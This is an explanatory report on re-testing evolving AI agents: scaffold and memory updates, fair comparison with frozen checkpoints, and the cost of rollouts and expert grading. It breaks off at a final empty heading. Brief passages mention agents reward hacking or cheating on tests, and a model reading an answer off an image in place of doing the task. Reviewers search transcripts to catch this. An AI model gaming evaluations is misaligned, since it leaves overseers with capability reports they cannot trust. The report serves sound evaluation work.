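# How often to re-test the capabilities of AI systems that keep changing, and what it costs

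## What it means to re-test an AI system that keeps changing

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that a developer, a regulator or an outside tester gives an AI system to find out what it can do. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards. For example, a model that can break into computer networks unaided needs tighter controls than one that cannot. But the results describe the system as it was on the day of the test, and many systems keep changing afterwards. Developers train them further, connect them to new tools and rewrite the software around them. Some systems also store notes on past work and consult them on later jobs. Re-testing means running all or part of the evaluation again to see whether such changes have added abilities that would alter the original decision.

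The tests behind a safety decision can involve hundreds of long tasks, and sometimes experts to grade the answers. Running them after every change would be expensive, so somebody has to choose when to run the full tests and when a smaller check is enough.

### The agent, the test and a frozen copy

Most of these systems are agents. An agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software. The software gives the model a task, then carries out each action the model chooses (such as running a command or opening a web page) and returns the result, until the model gives a final answer. This software, together with the tools and stored notes it manages, is the scaffold, which many researchers call a harness. A rollout is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to final answer.

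An AI agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another, so testers often run the same task several times. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, runs each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR summarizes such results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To find the 50% horizon, METR fits a curve of success rate against human time and finds where it crosses 50%. GPT-5's horizon was around 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent usually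 finishes them several times faster than the human.

Before the main run, METR works on elicitation, which means getting a system to perform as well as it can. Its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small, separate set of tasks. Without this step, a low score could mean either that the system lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

The full evaluation is the complete set of tests behind a decision, including any expert grading. A proxy suite is a small, cheap set of tests used to estimate what the full evaluation would show. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers keep changing its models, prompts and tools, and they check the versions on a benchmark of 519 questions. One run takes about three hours, and the study drew on 574 runs from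 52 days, or about eleven a day. Even with a program doing the grading, the cost was high enough that She and Lin looked for smaller substitutes.

In a harder case, a company deploys an agent that writes software and analyses data for its customers. Before release, the company runs a full evaluation of 500 agent tasks, some of which experts must grade, and the agent solves 250. The company then freezes a copy of the agent, called the reference checkpoint. The copy must include the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the scaffold's code, the tools, the contents of memory and the limits on computing. The live agent gets an update every month, so unless the company re-tests it, after a year it will be twelve updates past the version that was tested.

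### What can change, and what leaves the weights alone

Suppose the company updates the agent every month. In January it trains the model further on its customers' corrections. In February it adds a memory, so that the agent can save lessons from finished jobs and look them up later. In March it gives the agent a web browser. In April it rewrites the scaffold so that the agent checks its work before answering. In May it lets the agent spend ten million tokens on a task instead of one million (a token is a short piece of text, the unit in which a model reads and writes). Any of these updates could make the agent more capable, but only January's changes the model's weights.

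Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put the division in symbols. They write an agent at time *t* as

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold, and they split the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. (A token limit fits most naturally under control logic.) Training moves θ while Σ stays put; the other updates do the reverse, and they are typically faster to make and easier to undo. Ren and colleagues leave out whatever an agent holds only while it works on one task, such as a half-finished plan, because that vanishes when the task ends. February's memory survives from job to job, so it counts as a change to the system.

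Changes to the scaffold can be hard to separate from changes to the weights. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) discusses a system called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and a training step then uses that data to update the weights. An engineer might record this as normal operation of the scaffold, even though the weights have changed.

Developers may be tempted to re-test a system only when its model's weights change. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update" among the costs of changing the weights, and presents memory as a way for an agent to learn without changing them. But if memory can raise an agent's ability, developers who skip the evaluation to avoid that cost may miss a change in ability.

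### Higher scores from the same model

Developers can still improve a model after its main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys five groups of techniques for doing this: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for brief extra training. It compares them by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. The gain exceeded 5 for most of the techniques and 20 for some, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

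Davidson and colleagues' estimates are rough. They ran no experiments of their own and put little confidence in any single figure. Several of the techniques also involve some extra training, so the survey is stronger evidence for cheap gains than for gains that leave the model's weights unchanged. The survey led them to propose a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start at a capability level below the one that looks dangerous, to leave room for improvements that nobody has found yet.

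Later experiments hold the weights fixed. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on three benchmarks. For each pairing, it kept the model, tool set, budget and grading fixed and changed only the scaffold. Each model ran a set of tasks under a bare starting scaffold. The system grouped the failures by cause, and the same model proposed small edits to address them. The system kept an edit if it raised the score on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowered it on neither. All nine pairings improved, by between 3.5 and 40.6 percentage points. GLM-5 improved most, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of chores that span several applications. MiniMax M2.5 went from 42.2% to 53.9% on a benchmark of command-line tasks with three very small edits: create the output file early, use the right label for images, and stop and rethink after 50 tool messages.

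These numbers are inflated because the starting scaffold was minimal and because results on the second set of tasks helped determine which edits were kept, even though the model never saw the details of those tasks. An earlier experiment offers a cleaner check on the second problem. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent rewrite its own code over 80 rounds while the underlying model stayed fixed. Its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Many of the changes were to its tools, such as an editor that could view and replace a few lines instead of only whole files. On Polyglot, a coding benchmark that played no part in the search, the rewritten agent scored 28.9%, against 14.2% for the original. Some of that gain may come from more computing rather than better design, because the rewritten agent also made several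 attempts and picked the best.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with and without a memory of lessons that the agent drew from its own successes and failures. The agent relied on a language model's judgment of which attempts had succeeded. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. The average number of steps per task fell for both models, so longer attempts do not explain the gains.

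Tablan and colleagues found a larger effect with Claude Sonnet 5 on 97 simulated banking requests, each run four times. Success rose from 24.8% to 39.7% once the agent could store corrections to its failed attempts. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and because the requests were repeated, part of the gain came from the agent looking up how to do requests it had already got wrong. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) used a harder test, in which agents wrote memories during 100 tasks and then attempted 50 new ones of the same general kind. They solved 47 to 49 of the new tasks with memory and 39 without.

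One result is evidence against watching only the weights. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) reports on an embodied agent, which acts through a physical or simulated body. In a preregistered comparison, looking up past experience during the task beat training that experience into the weights by 23 percentage points. In an exploratory comparison on identical weights, success rose from 15 to 49 in 100 attempts when the researchers added the lookup.

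Still, many scaffold changes do little or nothing. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) ran ten rounds of automated scaffold search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and never beat the starting score of 70.8%. With Claude Opus 4.6, *Meta-Harness* (2026) reached 76.4% through automated search, compared with 74.7% for a hand-built scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that these two scaffolds, built by the models' own developers, did no better than METR's default ones for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Gains seem to be large when the starting scaffold is bare or suits the model badly, and small when engineers have already refined it. A developer may not know which case applies before running the test.

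### A fair comparison with the frozen copy

To learn whether the June agent can do more than the reference checkpoint, the company has to give both the same 500 tasks, because a fresh set might be easier. It also has to give both the same token budget. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use ten million tokens or more. If the reference checkpoint gets one million tokens and the June agent gets ten million, some of the apparent progress comes from the larger budget.

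Equal elicitation is harder to arrange. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 at one reasoning setting on 39 tasks that ask an agent to reproduce published research from its code. It solved 51.3% of them in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold. Much of the gap came from CORE-Agent runs in which the model gave up on the original code and tried to read the answer off an image. A tester who used CORE-Agent for the reference and Codex CLI for the update would report a 44-point gain even if the model had not changed.

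Using the same scaffold for both models can still create a difference between them or hide one. In CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, 49 points ahead of GPT-5.4, but with each model in its own maker's scaffold the scores were 92.3% and 94.9%. In tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original simple scaffold, 23.0% to 19.0%, but Claude led 59.5% to 33.0% in the evolved one. So equal elicitation has to mean equal effort, with as much time spent tuning the setup for the old version as for the new one, using the same kind of practice tasks.

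That raises a question about April, when the update was the scaffold itself. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends first deciding whether the test is meant to judge the underlying model or the deployed agent. Testers judging the model should try several scaffolds on each version. If they are judging the agent, the scaffold is part of what they are measuring, so they should run each version in the one it ships with. The company cares about what its customers can get the agent to do, so it needs to test the deployed agent. It can also run the old model in the new scaffold to learn where a gain came from.

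For May's update, a test that limits both versions to one million tokens would miss whatever the extra nine million make possible. Running both versions at both limits separates the effect of the token budget from the effect of other changes. For February's memory, the company should test with a copy of what the live agent has stored and discard anything the agent writes during the test. Otherwise each round of testing prepares the agent for the next, much as the repeated banking requests did.

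Even a fair comparison can mislead a company that looks only at the total score. In experiments by Nadgir and colleagues, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of that difference is due to chance, since results vary between rollouts. But an agent can also gain one ability and lose another while its total score stays the same, and a loss elsewhere doesn't offset a gain in a dangerous ability.

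### Cost, interval and missed change

The company has to trade off the number of rollouts in each test, the interval between tests, and the size of change it can miss. A full evaluation after every monthly update takes 6,000 rollouts a year at one per task, or twice that if the company also reruns the reference checkpoint each time. Quarterly testing cuts the 6,000 to 2,000, but an ability that appears just after a test can go unmeasured for three months. The company could instead test monthly with a proxy suite of 50 tasks, which takes 600 rollouts a year. Each task would be worth two points of the score, and an improvement of a few points would be hard to tell from the usual variation between rollouts. With a fixed number of rollouts a year, testing more often means running smaller tests, which can miss larger changes than a full evaluation would.

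## What one round of agent testing costs

The cost of the company's 6,000 rollouts a year would depend mostly on the model and the length of the tasks. In tests from 2026, one rollout cost from less than a cent to several hundred dollars, so a testing plan that one company could easily afford could be too expensive for another.

### The parts of the bill

The cost of one round is roughly

$$C = n\,k\,(m + e) + L + R$$

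where *n* is the number of tasks and *k* is the number of attempts at each, which makes *nk* rollouts. Each rollout costs *m* for the use of the model, which is the number of tokens it reads and writes multiplied by their prices. It also costs *e* for the computing environment, the rented machine on which the agent runs its commands. *L* is the cost of elicitation, and *R* is the cost of checking the transcripts (the step-by-step records of what the agent did). Tests that need human experts, whether to grade answers or to attempt the tasks as a baseline, cost more again.

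Suppose the company pays $2 per rollout for the model and 10 cents for the machine. One attempt at each of its 500 tasks costs $1,050, and six attempts at each cost $6,300. Elicitation costs the same either way, because the company only has to find a good setup once. Checking costs more, because there are six times as many transcripts.

### Why long tasks cost so much

Longer tasks raise every part of the bill except the number of rollouts, and model use rises fastest. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so at every step the scaffold sends it the whole history of the task so far. If each step adds *c* tokens to the history, a task of *S* steps needs about

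$$c\,(1 + 2 + \dots + S) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,S^2$$

input tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, that is about 5 million tokens for a task of 100 steps and 20 million for a task of 200. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the input. Some scaffolds shorten the history as they go, which slows this growth.

In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of finance work for construction firms, about 97% of the tokens were input. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well agents judge scientific ideas, raised its message limit from 15 to 30 and then 50, and token use often grew faster than the limit.

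Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models 77 command-line tasks, such as repairing a program that analyses climate data, with up to three hours for each. Across all the models, the first hour took 18% of the spending, the second 31% and the third 51%. By the formula above, an agent working at a steady pace for the full three hours would spend 11%, 33% and 56%. The third hour produced only 21% of the solved tasks, so a solution in that hour cost about $708, compared with $90 in the first.

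Those dollar figures are too high for most real users because Li and colleagues left out the discount, called caching, that model providers usually give on text they have recently processed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts cached tokens at around a tenth of the normal price. With the discount, the cost of resending the history is much lower, but it still grows with the square of the number of steps.

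Testers could save money by cutting off the last hour, but they would lose important results. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth of the 15 models instead of fourth. It used fewer steps per solved task than GPT-5.6 Sol, but each step took more than two minutes.

Failures are also expensive, because an agent that cannot solve a task tends to keep trying until its time runs out. Tasks that a model never solved accounted for between 83% and 99% of the cost of running it. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 15 models, cost an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it didn't. A re-test for new abilities has to include tasks that the system could not do last time, and these cost the most if it still can't do them.

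Testers can save tokens by stopping a run once its outcome looks certain. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained two small classifiers on records of past agents, one to recognize runs that would succeed and one to recognize runs that would fail. On the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of runs early and was right about 95% of the time. It saved 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens, and moved each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. The classifiers had not been trained on the agents they were tested on, which is some evidence that the method works on new agents. But if an update has taught an agent to recover from positions where earlier agents always got stuck, classifiers trained on those earlier agents could stop the run and record a failure just before the agent recovers.

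The other costs grow more slowly. Testers rent the machine by the hour and pay for it even when the agent is idle. In the tests by Li and colleagues, agents spent 48% to 76% of each run waiting for the model to reply. Practice runs during elicitation cost as much as real ones, so each adjustment to the scaffold becomes more expensive too. A person or program also has to read longer transcripts.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent

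In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an unusually full account of what agent testing costs. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. They cut the running time from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines.

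The cost of a run, in which one agent attempts every task in a benchmark, varies widely between benchmarks. ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data-analysis tasks, cost $13 per run on average. Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on websites, averaged more than $450. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on it because they estimated that would cost about $20,000.

Costs vary just as much within a single benchmark. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected prices from the live leaderboard in April 2026. A run of GAIA, whose questions combine web search with reasoning, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. A run of SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has only 50 tasks, cost between $4 and $1,600. Token prices account for much of the variation. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. The scaffold also affects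 the cost, because it determines how many steps the agent takes and how much text it sends at each step.

Higher spending often didn't improve accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called Browser-Use cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while GPT-5 in another scaffold, SeeAct, cost $171 and got 42%. Both the model and the scaffold differ, so the comparison doesn't show which accounts for the extra cost. Hugging Face gives a worse case from GAIA, where one agent built on OpenAI's o3 cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while a different agent cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher settings for how much a model reasons before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave the same or lower accuracy.

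That helps anyone who only wants an agent that works. It is less useful to a safety tester, who wants to know the most a system can do and can't tell in advance which setup will show it. The tester may therefore have to pay for the expensive setup even if it turns out to add nothing.

Even at a cost of $40,000, most of the results came from a single attempt per task. Kapoor and colleagues write that some benchmarks were too expensive, at thousands of dollars per model, for the repeated trials that would show how much a score depends on luck. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) suggests the same reason for single runs on OSWorld, which has more than 300 computer-use tasks and can cost thousands of dollars per model.

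Checking the transcripts proved essential. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on a customer-service benchmark when they found that its official scaffold was showing the agents examples from the test itself, and they discarded the results. They found the problem by using a language model to search the transcripts for suspicious behaviour; the scores alone would not have revealed it. On three other benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing software package in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed, so a tester who doesn't check the transcripts may mistake a technical fault for a lack of ability.

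The automated reader needs checking too. People reviewed samples of the transcripts it flagged on three benchmarks and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not measure how many problems it missed, which would have meant reading many long transcripts it had not flagged.

### Prices in 2026

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Shi and colleagues collected more recent costs from a public leaderboard in June 2026, and Li and colleagues published theirs in October. The table gives only the cost of model use.

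| Test and source | Rollouts | Model | Cost of the round | Cost per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction finance, *CFAgentBench* | 200 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $57 | $0.29 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Shi and colleagues | 500 | GPT-5.5 | $760 | $1.52 |
| GAIA, Shi and colleagues | 165 | GPT-5.5 | $122 | $0.74 |
| GAIA, Shi and colleagues | 165 | Claude 5 | $1,305 | $7.91 |
| Three-hour command-line tasks, Li and colleagues | 77 | Hunyuan hy4 | $285 | $3.71 |
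| Three-hour command-line tasks, Li and colleagues | 77 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5,205 | $67.60 |
| Three-hour command-line tasks, Li and colleagues | 77 | GPT-6 Astra | $30,581 | $397.16 |

The first row shows that agent testing can still be cheap. It covers 40 short tasks with five attempts at each, and open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) would do them for between $0.78 and $2.98. In the last row, testing one model on one benchmark costs about three-quarters as much as the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues reconstructed the last row's figure from token counts and list prices without the caching discount. But even with a large discount, GPT-6 Astra would still be far above the 2025 average of $1.84.

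The company with 6,000 rollouts a year would spend about $1,700 on model use at the rate in the first row, $9,100 at GPT-5.5's rate on SWE-bench Verified, and $2.4 million at GPT-6 Astra's rate on three-hour tasks.

### When GPU time sets the floor

In some tests, the computing environment costs as much as the model. OpenAI's MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on one GPU (the type of chip used for training models) for each of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. One attempt at all 75 takes 1,800 GPU-hours, which Hugging Face calculates would cost $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. Tokens for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, bring the total to about $5,500. Three attempts each by six models would cost close to $100,000.

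*ResearchGym* (2026) is a smaller test of the same kind, in which agents try to improve on the methods of published research. One pass costs a little over $300 for the model and about $360 for the GPU. METR's RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks of up to eight hours each, on one to six GPUs, so one pass takes between 56 and 336 GPU-hours.

The agents in these tests have to train models and wait for the results, so a test costs at least as much as the GPU time it uses. Using a cheaper language model doesn't shorten the wait, and cutting the GPU hours gives the agent a different and probably harder task.

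### One to two weeks for a round

Renting more machines can shorten the runs, but people do much of the remaining work. In METR's description of its time-horizon evaluation, staff first arrange access to the model. For an unreleased model, they set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the software interface. For an open-weight model, they look for a provider that serves it correctly and keeps none of the data, because many of METR's tasks are secret. They then carry out elicitation on the small practice set of tasks.

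The main test then takes about 1,000 runs at six attempts per task, which implies around 170 tasks. The runs would finish in about a day if nothing went wrong. In practice, the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR has to restart some runs.

Afterwards, staff check whether the model had enough tokens to show what it could do and whether it cheated. An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Staff, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then examine each flagged run and settle its score. If 5% of 1,000 runs need review and two people each spend 20 minutes on every flagged run, the review takes about 33 person-hours. A transcript from a task lasting several hours could easily take longer to review.

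The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR says it is trying to speed this up, but for now it can't test every model. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

A company that re-tests its own agent can skip some of this, since it already has access and a working setup. It can't skip elicitation if the update changed the scaffold or the model. It also can't reuse last month's review of cheating, since a more capable agent may have found new ways to cheat.

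### The bill for a year

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard gives a rough basis for an annual budget. Its $40,000 cost for nine models works out to about $4,400 per model for one pass. Attempting each task eight times, to tell a real change from luck, would raise the cost to about $35,600 per model. The last column of the table is based on one attempt per task by GPT-6 Astra, at the prices Li and colleagues calculated.

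| Interval between rounds | Nine benchmarks, one attempt | Nine benchmarks, eight attempts | 77 three-hour tasks, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $18,000 | $142,000 | $122,000 |
| One month | $53,000 | $427,000 | $367,000 |
| One week | $231,000 | $1.85 million | $1.59 million |

These figures cover only computing, not elicitation or staff review. They also don't reflect differences in cost between models. The $4,400 covers more than one setup, because Kapoor and colleagues tried several scaffolds and reasoning settings, making 186 runs in all, or about 20 per model. If the $40,000 covered all of those runs, running nine benchmarks in a single setup would cost closer to $1,900. The $4,400 figure is more suitable for a tester who tries several setups each round, as a careful one would.

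A large developer can afford this testing. Weekly rounds would cost $1.85 million a year, or 2% to 4% of the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face estimates it costs to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). When a developer tests its own models, it also pays for chips and electricity rather than the list prices behind these figures. Outside testers face much tighter limits. Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's default spending cap was $5,000 a month, even for customers in its highest tier. Running every test once would use up nearly all of that, and running every test eight times would need special permission.

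A large developer is more likely to run short of staff time. If a round takes two weeks from setup to final scores, weekly testing requires enough people to run two rounds at all times. The company would also approve each update before it finished testing the previous one.

### Whether falling prices will solve the problem

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question with GPT-5.6 Luna. If agent testing got cheaper at the same rate, the $35,600 round would cost about $2,700 after one year and $210 after two.

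But Roodman and Bye measured tasks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. These tasks are much shorter than agent tasks and don't involve a growing history of commands and results. Their estimate is also for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. A company that re-tests its agent must pay for the model inside that agent, even when another model could get the same score for less.

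The cost of testing the best models has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues studied prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the leading model of the day on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The cost of running the leading model rose because new models are often larger and write much more before they answer. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the test costs ten times as much.

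Their evidence on agents is thin, because only one of their three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, tests agents, and they had only 21 prices for it. They estimated that the price of achieving a fixed score fell 4.7-fold a year, but the margin of error includes no fall at all. The average cost of running the benchmark stayed about level, though for some models it reached thousands of dollars. The October figures from Li and colleagues are consistent with the rising costs at the frontier. GPT-6 Astra solved or very nearly solved 37 of the 77 tasks, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but cost almost six times as much.

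If an agent keeps the same model while its memory, tools and scaffold change, the model's price may never fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that companies rarely change the price of a proprietary model once it is on sale, and saw only one case in their data. Kapoor and colleagues note an exception, in which OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. But a company can't count on a price cut when it budgets for a year of testing.

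Tasks are also getting longer. Li and colleagues doubled the time limit of their earlier benchmark from 90 minutes to three hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so testing the strongest models will require longer tasks. If the price of a token halves while the number of steps doubles, an agent that resends its full history costs twice as much to test as before. Caching reduces this increase, as does a scaffold that summarizes old steps.

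A tester pays for an agent to do hundreds of jobs. Most of the money goes on failures, and nobody has a use for the finished work. An agent may do a job for far less than a human expert would charge, but that comparison applies to a customer who pays for one job and keeps the result.

Falling model prices make testing cheaper when the question stays the same. A regulator, for example, might want to know whether cheap models can now do what only the best models could two years ago. That test gets cheaper each year because the models that could pass it get cheaper. A developer that switches its agent to a cheaper model that performs as well would also spend less on both testing and running the agent.

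Other costs fall slowly, if at all. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing drops about 30% a year. At that rate, the $2,700 cost of GPU time in MLE-Bench would take about two years to halve. Cheaper tokens would do little to shorten METR's timetable of one to two weeks, since the runs take only about a day and the rest is spent on setup, repairs and review.

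## What human experts add to the cost

The cost formula for a round of testing left out human experts, who on some tests cost more than the model and the machines together. Before any system takes the test, experts write the tasks and the marking schemes, called rubrics, and they often attempt the tasks themselves to provide a human baseline. Someone then has to grade every version of the system, so a company that tests twice as often pays twice as much for grading but nothing extra for the tasks.

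That holds only until the tasks become too easy. If the tasks cost *F* to make and stay useful for *Y* years, and grading costs *G* in each of *r* rounds a year, the yearly cost of human work is

$$H = \frac{F}{Y} + r\,G$$

Faster progress in AI shortens *Y*. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 of Nadgir and colleagues' research tasks in one scaffold, so no later version can score higher on them in that scaffold. The replacement tasks will usually be longer, which makes the new baseline more expensive. METR's RE-Bench has a baseline of 71 attempts by experts, according to Hugging Face. At up to eight hours each, that is as much as 568 hours of work. If each attempt took a working week, the total would be 71 weeks.

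### PaperBench, from rubric to grade

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. The agent gets each paper, with some clarifications from the paper's authors, and writes a program that should reproduce the results. The testers run that program on a fresh machine and grade it against a rubric the agent never sees.

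Each rubric is a tree that starts with a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions, and splits it into narrower ones until an expert could check each in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these small requirements. Each gets a pass or a fail, and a weighted average combines the results up the tree into a single score.

One of each paper's original authors helped to write its rubric. Each rubric took several weeks to produce, including several full days of an expert's work. For the human baseline, eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning attempted four of the papers, working part-time for up to four weeks. On three of those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

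That work doesn't have to be repeated for the next agent, but the runs and the grading do. A 12-hour attempt by o1 at one paper cost about $400, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours. If "several full days" means 40 hours for each paper and "tens of hours" means 30, writing all the rubrics takes 800 hours and grading one round takes 600. At $100 an hour, the grading would cost $60,000, about 7.5 times as much as running the agent.

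Starace and colleagues therefore built a model judge, a language model that does the grading. For each requirement, the judge receives the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files from the agent's work. With o3-mini as the judge, grading cost about $66 a paper, or $1,320 for the benchmark. A year of monthly grading would cost about $16,000 instead of $720,000.

To test how reliable its AI judge was, PaperBench had people grade every requirement by hand in partial replications of five papers, then compared the judge's passes and fails with theirs. The comparison used F1, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found. A perfect judge scores 1. The o3-mini judge scored 0.83, and random guessing scored 0.49. Using o1 as the judge raised the score only to 0.84 but increased the cost to $830 a paper. For 20 papers, that would be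 twice the cost of the agent's runs.

The o3-mini judge was still wrong on about one requirement in six, and five papers is a small sample. Wrong passes and wrong fails can cancel out in the total. A consistent bias towards passing also does little harm when comparing two versions, because it raises both scores. The comparison becomes unreliable when the judge's errors differ between the old version and the new one.

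PaperBench Code-Dev, a version of PaperBench that grades the agent's code without running it, halves the cost of the runs and cuts grading to $10 a paper. But o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48).

### Experts grading professional work

PaperBench's rubrics break the grading into small questions, but a grader often has to judge a legal memo or a building plan as a whole. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, across 44 occupations. A typical task took a professional seven hours, and each task went through about five human reviews before it entered the test.

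Experts in the relevant occupation grade a model on the public set of 220 tasks by comparing its work with a professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison took more than an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each output, which comes to 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work, per model.

The experts agreed only 70.8% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Using one grader per output would cut the grading hours by two-thirds but make each result depend more on who graded it.

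*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a much cheaper way to grade. Its test has 240 freelance projects, such as architectural plans and animated videos, which took professionals an average of 28.9 hours each. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the professional's. They can stop once they find a serious flaw, and evaluations averaged 11.4 minutes. With three evaluators per project, grading one agent takes about 137 person-hours.

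The one-off work was also cheap. Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 finished pieces of work from freelancers for an average of $41 each, or about $22,500 in total. The projects they kept as their human baseline had originally cost more than $140,000 to produce.

The evaluators used by Mazeika and colleagues agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of good grading than it looks, because the best agent in 2025 completed only 2.5% of the projects, and evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed every time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex. If it does, grading will need more time or more experienced people.

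Better agents also cost more to run. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which updates the Remote Labor Index, budgeted $50 per project for most models and $150 for Anthropic's Fable 5. That allows up to $36,000 for Fable 5 to attempt all 240 projects. Grading those attempts would cost about $13,700, even at $100 an hour.

### Trials with human participants

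Grading a model's own work can't settle safety questions about what a person can do with the model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The participants worked on five laboratory tasks, and staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

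The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $450,000, not including the laboratory, materials and staff. Repeating the trial for each new version of a model would cost nearly as much each time.

The models also changed during the trial. Participants who could use language models got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended, so the results cover a mixture of models. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, and an agent updated monthly would have had seven updates by then.

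### Why calendar time sets the limit

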